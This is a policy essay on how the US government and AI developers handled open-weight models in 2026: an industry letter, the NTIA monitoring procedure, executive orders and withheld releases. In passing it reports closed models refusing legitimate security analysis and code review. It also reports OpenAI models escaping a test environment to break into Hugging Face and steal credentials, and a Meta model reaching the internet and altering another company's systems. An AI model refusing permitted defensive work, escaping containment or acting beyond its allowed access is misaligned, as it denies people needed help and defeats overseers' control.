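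Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, and the new model had strengthened the case for limits. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, reports that the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries discussed options including sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

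The industry's open letter appeared on 24 July. An early copy lists 25 organisations, PPC Land counted 77 three days later, and 235 had signed by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed, as did Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

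The letter, which Microsoft organised, is partly a warning about dependence on closed companies rather than on open models. It argues that open weights let a business keep control of its data, adapt a model to its needs and avoid being tied to one supplier. Startups and universities can build on a strong model without paying to train one, and can use a small, cheap model for routine work. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique. It asks the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

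The letter concedes that open weights carry risks but calls for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". A government that followed this advice literally would act only after people had been hurt, when Collingridge expected control to be most difficult.

After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. It backed open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of copying one of Anthropic's models through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the review rules that followed in August placed no limits on open models already released.

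This looks like the Collingridge dilemma, but it is hard to say how much of the resistance came from dependence. The 2025 proposals also failed, when Qwen had around a third of the downloads it would have by March 2026. The officials who stopped them were worried about innovation, and Axios mentions no campaign by users. Dependence was much greater in 2026, yet the proposals went further up the government because the models also looked more dangerous. Evidence of danger can grow as fast as dependence, and the outcome then depends on which one officials find more pressing.

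Many of the signatories also had other reasons to object. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft rents out computing power. The Decoder reports that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would use security concerns to lock in their own position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. OpenAI's signature seems at odds with reports that it had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, although a company can support open weights and still want limits on particular companies.

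### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Recent evidence supported the letter's claim that defenders need open models. In July, intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attack began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. An AI agent ran the whole operation, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

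Hugging Face staff first sent that log to leading closed models for analysis. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attacker had been its own models, which had escaped from a test environment.

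Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that if the US had banned Chinese models, an American company under attack would have had only the models that refused to help, and that nobody would have seen this drawback of a ban until the attack was under way.

Sherman's argument holds against a ban on use. It is weaker against restrictions in general, because Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do the work and run on its own machines, but not necessarily a Chinese one. Companies with closed models can meet part of that need. OpenAI reports that it later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. If Hugging Face had been in the programme in early July, closed models might have processed the log, but the attack data would still have gone to an outside supplier.

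Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models. It recommends that defenders choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before anything goes wrong. The company's business depends on open models, so this restraint makes its account more credible.

Refusals also get in the way of ordinary security work. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng (2026), an AI researcher and co-founder of Coursera, describes asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check his team's own open-source software for flaws. Both stopped before finishing, so the team completed the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng adds that several security officers had complained to his team about the same problem.

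Defenders' dependence on open models is unusual because it grows as the models become more dangerous. A company can keep sorting customer complaints with a 2025 model for years, but a company that uses one for cyber defence may fall behind attackers with newer models. Withholding models above a threshold of hacking ability would therefore deny defenders the ones they most want to download. If closed developers got better at recognising defenders and vetted them before an emergency, defenders would depend less on open models.

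### What users would lose

Collingridge's argument assumes that control means taking away something people already use, as a ban on using Chinese models would. A rule against publishing new models above a certain capability level would be different, because everyone would keep the weights they had already downloaded.

A company that has spent $100,000 adapting an open model to its product would have to spend a similar amount adapting a replacement if the government banned the use of that model. A ban before the company started would have avoided this extra cost, so waiting makes control more expensive. If the government bans only future releases, the company keeps its adapted model. It pays for new adaptation only when it decides to upgrade, which it would have paid for anyway, so most of the cost that Collingridge had in mind disappears.

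The company does lose the upgrades, but how much that matters depends on what it sells. The firm that sorts complaints might never notice, while the maker of a coding tool would fall behind within months as its rivals moved to better closed models. The toolmaker might also have to buy its model from a rival, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding tools of their own.

A capability threshold would also not affect most downloads. Lambert and Brand found that about three quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. OpenAI's researchers warned in 2025 that small models may become dangerous too, but a rule written in 2026 would have affected only the largest.

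Large models look more important when measured by use. Xiaomi released a 309-billion-parameter model in December 2025, and by January 2026 it was handling 27.2% of the text processed by the most popular open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. In the same data, Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. People who use a model through a service like this can switch to another almost at once, so they depend very little on any one model. They depend more on the steady arrival of better and cheaper ones.

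Wide use of a closed model does not by itself stop a government from restricting it. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to an Axios article on the company's isolation. Many businesses were paying for those models at the time. The government could do this because one company controlled every copy. Willison thinks the episode made it reasonable for the letter's signatories to worry about a ban on open models. A restriction on closed models can thus increase dependence on open ones, which are harder to take away.

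### Which kinds of dependence create resistance

Those who earn money from new releases have the most to lose from a rule on them. Hosting companies, chip makers and firms that build products on the newest open model are few, rich and well organised. Nvidia started an alliance for open security tools during the July dispute, and according to The Decoder it grew from a handful of members to more than 230. These businesses would probably fight a threshold even if their existing models stayed legal.

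Scientists would mostly be easier to satisfy, because reproducing a study's result requires the exact model version it used, not a newer one. Researchers who study the most capable models would lose more. Engineers would have less reason to resist than one might expect, since much of what they learn about running and adapting one open model carries over to others that remain available.

Restriction is harder when governments depend on open models. The US cannot order another country to abandon a national programme built on Qwen, and as long as such programmes exist, Chinese developers can gain customers and prestige by releasing more models. Foreign dependence would therefore do little to stop the US from passing a restriction, but it could make the restriction less effective.

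The events of July 2026 are weaker evidence than they seem that dependence on open models would obstruct later restriction. Officials were discussing measures, including some that would have affected current use, against one country's models, and companies reacted to those measures. Nobody asked the companies to accept a limit on new releases above a stated level of danger. Google and OpenAI already apply capability thresholds to their own models, so they could have signed the letter and supported such a limit without contradiction. No one has yet tested how strongly hosting companies would oppose one.

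A ban on use by businesses also targets the wrong people, as Anthropic pointed out, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. Attackers could keep the weights and ignore the law. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce once anyone can download the files. This kind of restriction therefore provokes the most resistance but would do little to reduce misuse.

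### Using dependence to pay for safety

People who rely on open models have reasons to make them safer. A bank that builds on an open model, for example, wants to know whether the model will leak data or write insecure code, and it can afford tests that a hobbyist cannot. Having more users also means more people looking for faults. But customers pay to protect themselves, and they have little reason to find out whether the same model could help someone attack other people.

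Two proposals would use the demand for open models to get them tested for wider harms. In one, the Manhattan Institute suggests giving American AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. Users would get the steady supply they now look for in Chinese models. They would also have less reason to object when a model was withheld for failing its evaluation, since the failure would delay one release without ending the series.

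The weakness of a schedule is that it creates pressure to meet it. Companies that had planned products around a spring release would press the evaluators to approve it, and the developer would risk losing its legal protection if it fell behind. The arrangement works only if the evaluators can refuse approval several times in a row.

Just Security's article proposes requiring both Chinese and American models to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before they can enter the American market. Developers' dependence on American customers would give the government leverage. A developer that earns 30% of its income from them has a strong reason to pass, while one that earns 1% can ignore the rule. But much of the money from open models goes to the companies that host them, so the rule would work best if it applied to the hosts, and there are few enough large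 ones to inspect.

Hosts could refuse to offer a model that had failed its tests, but people could still download the weights elsewhere and run them privately. A rule against hosting such models would reduce misuse mainly by influencing developers before publication, when they weigh the sales they would lose against the cost of making the model safer or keeping it closed.

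## What the position has changed in practice

People who think open models are safe now but may be dangerous later have postponed a decision about release. To make it later, they need a sign to watch for, a result that would make them act, and the power to act on it. The American government and several developers faced that decision in 2026, so we can compare their plans with what they did.

### The American plan of 2024

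In October 2023 President Biden ordered a review of large models whose weights anyone can download, and NTIA reported on them in July 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three courses: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose the second. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule them out for future models. It added that a ban would deprive the government of much of the evidence it needed, because researchers learn about open models by using them.

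NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed a procedure for responding to the risks of open models. For each risk, officials would choose at least one leading indicator (an early sign of what open models will soon be able to do), a threshold at which the government would consider acting, and a set of possible responses. The most obvious indicator was the ability of closed models, since open models usually catch up. NTIA called the time this takes the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to keep measuring it.

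The government's possible responses varied widely in strength. It could require a licence before release, allow access only through an interface, or make hosting platforms remove restricted weights. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and limit something else an attacker needs, such as physical materials, or make the targets harder to attack.

NTIA warned that restrictions aimed at an ability might work only before an open model has it, and admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The plan therefore depended on officials building that capacity while restrictions could still work.

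Organizations disagreed about how far open models lagged behind closed ones. In comments that NTIA collected, the Center for AI Policy estimated the lag at about 18 months and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the lag was shrinking. It said an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2, while Meta's Llama 2 had rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight. By July 2026, AISI was measuring a lag of four to seven months for hacking.

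### What Washington did in 2026

The indicator moved in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build complete exploits. By then, CAISI was carrying out one part of NTIA's plan by testing open models against closed ones. But the government had fewer legal tools than before. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a January 2025 rule had restricted exports of the weights of the largest closed models but exempted open ones. The Commerce Department rescinded it that May, the Harvard Law Review notes, before it had created the export category that would have covered weights.

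President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The signed order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not allow these provisions to be used to create a mandatory licence for publishing models.

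This resembles NTIA's procedure, since it attaches a threshold to an indicator. But the threshold is secret and applies only to hacking, and a developer that crosses it is only invited to cooperate. The order went further on defence. It directed agencies to harden federal systems, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). NTIA had included measures of this kind among its responses, so in one sense the government has begun the response that was left for later.

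#### The August framework

On 4 August officials discussed the details of the voluntary review with AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the review would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and that American companies' open models were exempt. Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

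Open models that are exempt at first may face review if they later make a breakthrough in capability, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a report on the Chinese state news agency's website that cites American media. This is almost word for word the "safe now, dangerous later" position, and the reports don't define a breakthrough. The White House did not publish the framework, and in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

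#### Force against closed models

The government was much tougher on closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department was concerned about a reported jailbreak, according to ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

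Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that officials had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after the action against Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as voluntary.

The strictest measures therefore applied to models whose developers can withdraw or repair them, while models that nobody can recall were exempt.

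#### Tests that came after release

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight days after the assessment. CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 came out 20 days after Z.ai published the weights.

The reports help people choose a model. In its full report on GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed help with building exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. But an assessment published three weeks after release cannot affect the decision to release.

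#### The law in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no federal rule required an American developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights, however capable the model was. The June order explicitly imposed no such requirement, and the August framework reportedly exempted open models. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Center for American Progress describes two federal bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to regulate the most capable models.

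The proposed ban on Chinese models had not become policy either. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Officials and companies were relying on bans on government purchases, technical barriers to distillation and support for American open models. The European Union had gone further. Its AI Act already places duties on the developers of the largest open models, but it does not forbid them to publish the weights.

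### Releases that developers held back

The table lists the clearest cases in which a developer withheld, delayed or limited a language model because of its capabilities or because of government concern about it.

| Model | What the developer did | Reason | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Released it in four sizes over nine months in 2019 | Fear of fake news, impersonation and spam | Yes |
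| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Postponed it in July 2025 | More safety tests | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Limited it to selected organisations from April 2026 | It could build exploits by itself | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Took them offline for more than two weeks in June 2026 | Export licence requirement after a reported jailbreak | No |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Limited it to a small group from 26 June 2026 | Government request | No |
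| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Delayed the weights by two weeks in August 2026 | Its hacking ability had grown faster than expected | Yes, since 28 August |

OpenAI eventually published the weights of GPT-2 and gpt-oss, and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3. An honest process would have led to the release of GPT-2 and gpt-oss, because OpenAI's tests and monitoring found little to worry about. The release of GLM-5.3 is harder to explain this way, because Z.ai released the model after announcing that it had a worrying ability.

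#### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai used the delay to test the model, strengthen its controls and give selected security partners early access. GLM-5.3's licence has only one security condition, 凤凰网 reports: organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service. This affects a few large cloud companies but does not restrict an attacker who downloads the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release, according to Axios, and presented the release as giving defenders "an open shield". It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

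The two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights probably changed little. Anthropic's researchers later got around the released model's safeguards most of the time with simple techniques, so any strengthening during the delay did not achieve much. The delay gave defenders some time, but it made up only a tenth of the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of the weights. Most of that head start came from Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview.

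During the delay, on 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills at or near the level of the best models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, he linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI had signed the industry's letter in defence of open weights less than a month earlier. It also competes with Z.ai, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face weeks before the warning. Z.ai published the weights on schedule.

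#### Meta's changes of course

Meta was for years the best-known American supporter of open weights. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. In July 2026 Meta offered its Muse Spark 1.1 model only through an interface. Weeks later Meta disclosed that a testing company's mistake had let the model reach the internet during a hacking test, and that the model had altered an outside company's systems.

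Meta nevertheless planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, treats publishing weights as a business decision separate from safety. Meta may have had a safety reason for each decision. For example, it could have judged version 1.2 below the level at which its framework forbids publication, but outsiders cannot tell without a published assessment.

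### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The events of 2026 show how little time an evidence-based rule has.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the Mythos Preview announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | 56 |
| 4 August | Officials discuss the voluntary framework with companies | 119 |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
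| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | 163 |
| 27 October | Mozilla ships the fix that stops GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox | 203 |

The government used 119 of the 143 days to produce a voluntary review that leaves out open models. Even if the review had covered them, officials would have had 24 days to test GLM-5.3 and persuade a Chinese company to keep it closed. The most convincing evidence about GLM-5.3, such as the attacks on Firefox, came from people using the published weights, so a rule that requires this kind of evidence will always come too late to prevent the release.

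Test results from July could have misled officials into thinking that open models were still far from dangerous. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open model at hacking, on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. It never ran code of its own choosing on a target, the most serious result the test measures, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. The next month Z.ai reported a much higher score for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark.

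Officials would therefore have to act on a forecast that an ability seen in a closed model will soon appear in an open one. Forecasting that an open model will have an ability is easier than forecasting how much harm people will do with it, so some restrictions will turn out to be unnecessary.

Suppose officials become worried about four abilities over several years, and one of them really is dangerous. Each restriction costs users $2 billion in lost benefits, and restricting the dangerous ability prevents $20 billion of harm. Restricting all four costs $8 billion and prevents $20 billion of harm, so acting on weak evidence is worthwhile.

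If there is a 75% chance that a developer in another country publishes an equivalent model, the expected saving falls to $5 billion, and the same policy loses $3 billion. It breaks even when that chance is 60%. If officials could tell which of the four abilities was dangerous, they could restrict only that one for $2 billion, which would produce a net gain even at 75%. Better tests and foreign cooperation can therefore partly substitute for each other. These figures are invented, and they leave out the time that a delay gives defenders even when a rival publishes later.

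All four key open releases that Lambert listed for the year up to August 2026 came from Chinese companies, so an American rule on publication would have stopped none of them. NTIA warned in 2024 that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries.

### The case for having waited

The case for waiting is strongest for the models of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's simulated attacker, with a million-dollar budget, could not make gpt-oss good at hacking, and the Active Site trial found no large gain for novices in the laboratory. A ban in 2024 would have prevented little harm, and it would have taken capable models away from many scientists and companies, and from defenders like those at Hugging Face.

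An early rule would probably also have restricted the wrong models. Biden's order described the models of concern partly by size, as having "tens of billions of parameters". NTIA pointed out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of tests. A rule based on the order's description would have covered the weaker model and left out the stronger one. Officials could have corrected the rule later, but companies would already have organised their work around it.

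Another argument against restricting American open models concerns China. Simon Hedlin, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), expects that if the United States gave up open models, Chinese ones would spread to more countries and the safety risks would grow. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work would probably not slow China.

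Hedlin proposes using the time to make open models safer. The government would promise to pay tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met standards for performance and safety, and would buy such models for its own agencies. The leading closed companies would sell other American developers the right to train on their models' outputs. Hedlin likens sharing the resulting safety methods with China to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

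This plan relies on removing dangerous abilities from models in a way that users cannot undo, and no method can do this yet. Some of the money would have to pay for research that may fail, and the strongest models released in the meantime would still carry the risk.

The defence also justifies less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It is a good argument against restricting the models of 2024, but not for delaying work on choosing thresholds, agreeing on responses and talking to other governments. NTIA wanted the government to do that work while it held off on restrictions.

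### The charge of never deciding

Critics of waiting can point out that the threshold for concern keeps moving. NTIA advised against restrictions on "currently available systems" in 2024, and the 2026 framework reportedly put off reviewing open models until a later breakthrough. Each judgement may have been right at the time, but policymakers could repeat the same reasoning for every new model.

MacCarthy makes the most detailed case against the American exemption. He agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to excuse them from a safety review, because any grounds the government has for reviewing a closed model also apply to an open one. He thinks the exemption resulted partly from a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign set out to stop a ban, and the exemption went further than that required.

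Reviewers can test what an open model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the usual objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy's answer is that people can also strip safety features from closed models, through fine-tuning or by distilling them into another model. That answer is weaker, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off access.

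MacCarthy also argues that banning models that fail a review would be useful even after their weights are public, which many people doubt. Without the power to ban these models, the government could not enforce its reviews. He says most people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He expects a ban to push dangerous models into the same underground markets where stolen credit cards are sold.

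How much a ban would help depends on the attacker. A ransomware gang already uses those markets, so a ban would hardly affect it. A novice might never find the model, or might download a fake one containing malware. A ban would reduce the number of attackers much more than it would reduce the success rate of the most skilled. This matters most for harms where novices would gain the most from a capable model.

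The United States could answer the criticism that it never decides by publishing specific indicators, thresholds and responses under NTIA's procedure. For hacking, officials could have written in 2024 that the indicator was the ability of closed models to build exploits, and that the threshold was the first model to build complete ones without human help. The response might have been to review every model near that level, open or closed, and to fund urgent repairs to critical software. Mythos Preview would have crossed that threshold on 7 April, with 143 days left. The classified test under the June order may contain something similar, but developers abroad cannot prepare for a threshold they have never seen, and voters cannot tell whether officials ignored it.

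Both sides of the American argument think a lasting rule needs China's agreement, but they disagree about how to get it. Hedlin thinks Washington needs strong open models of its own, because otherwise a proposal for shared standards would look like an attempt to cripple a rival's industry. MacCarthy thinks any model sold in the United States should have to meet American safety requirements, and he argues that the government's exemption for open models has removed a reason for China to cooperate.
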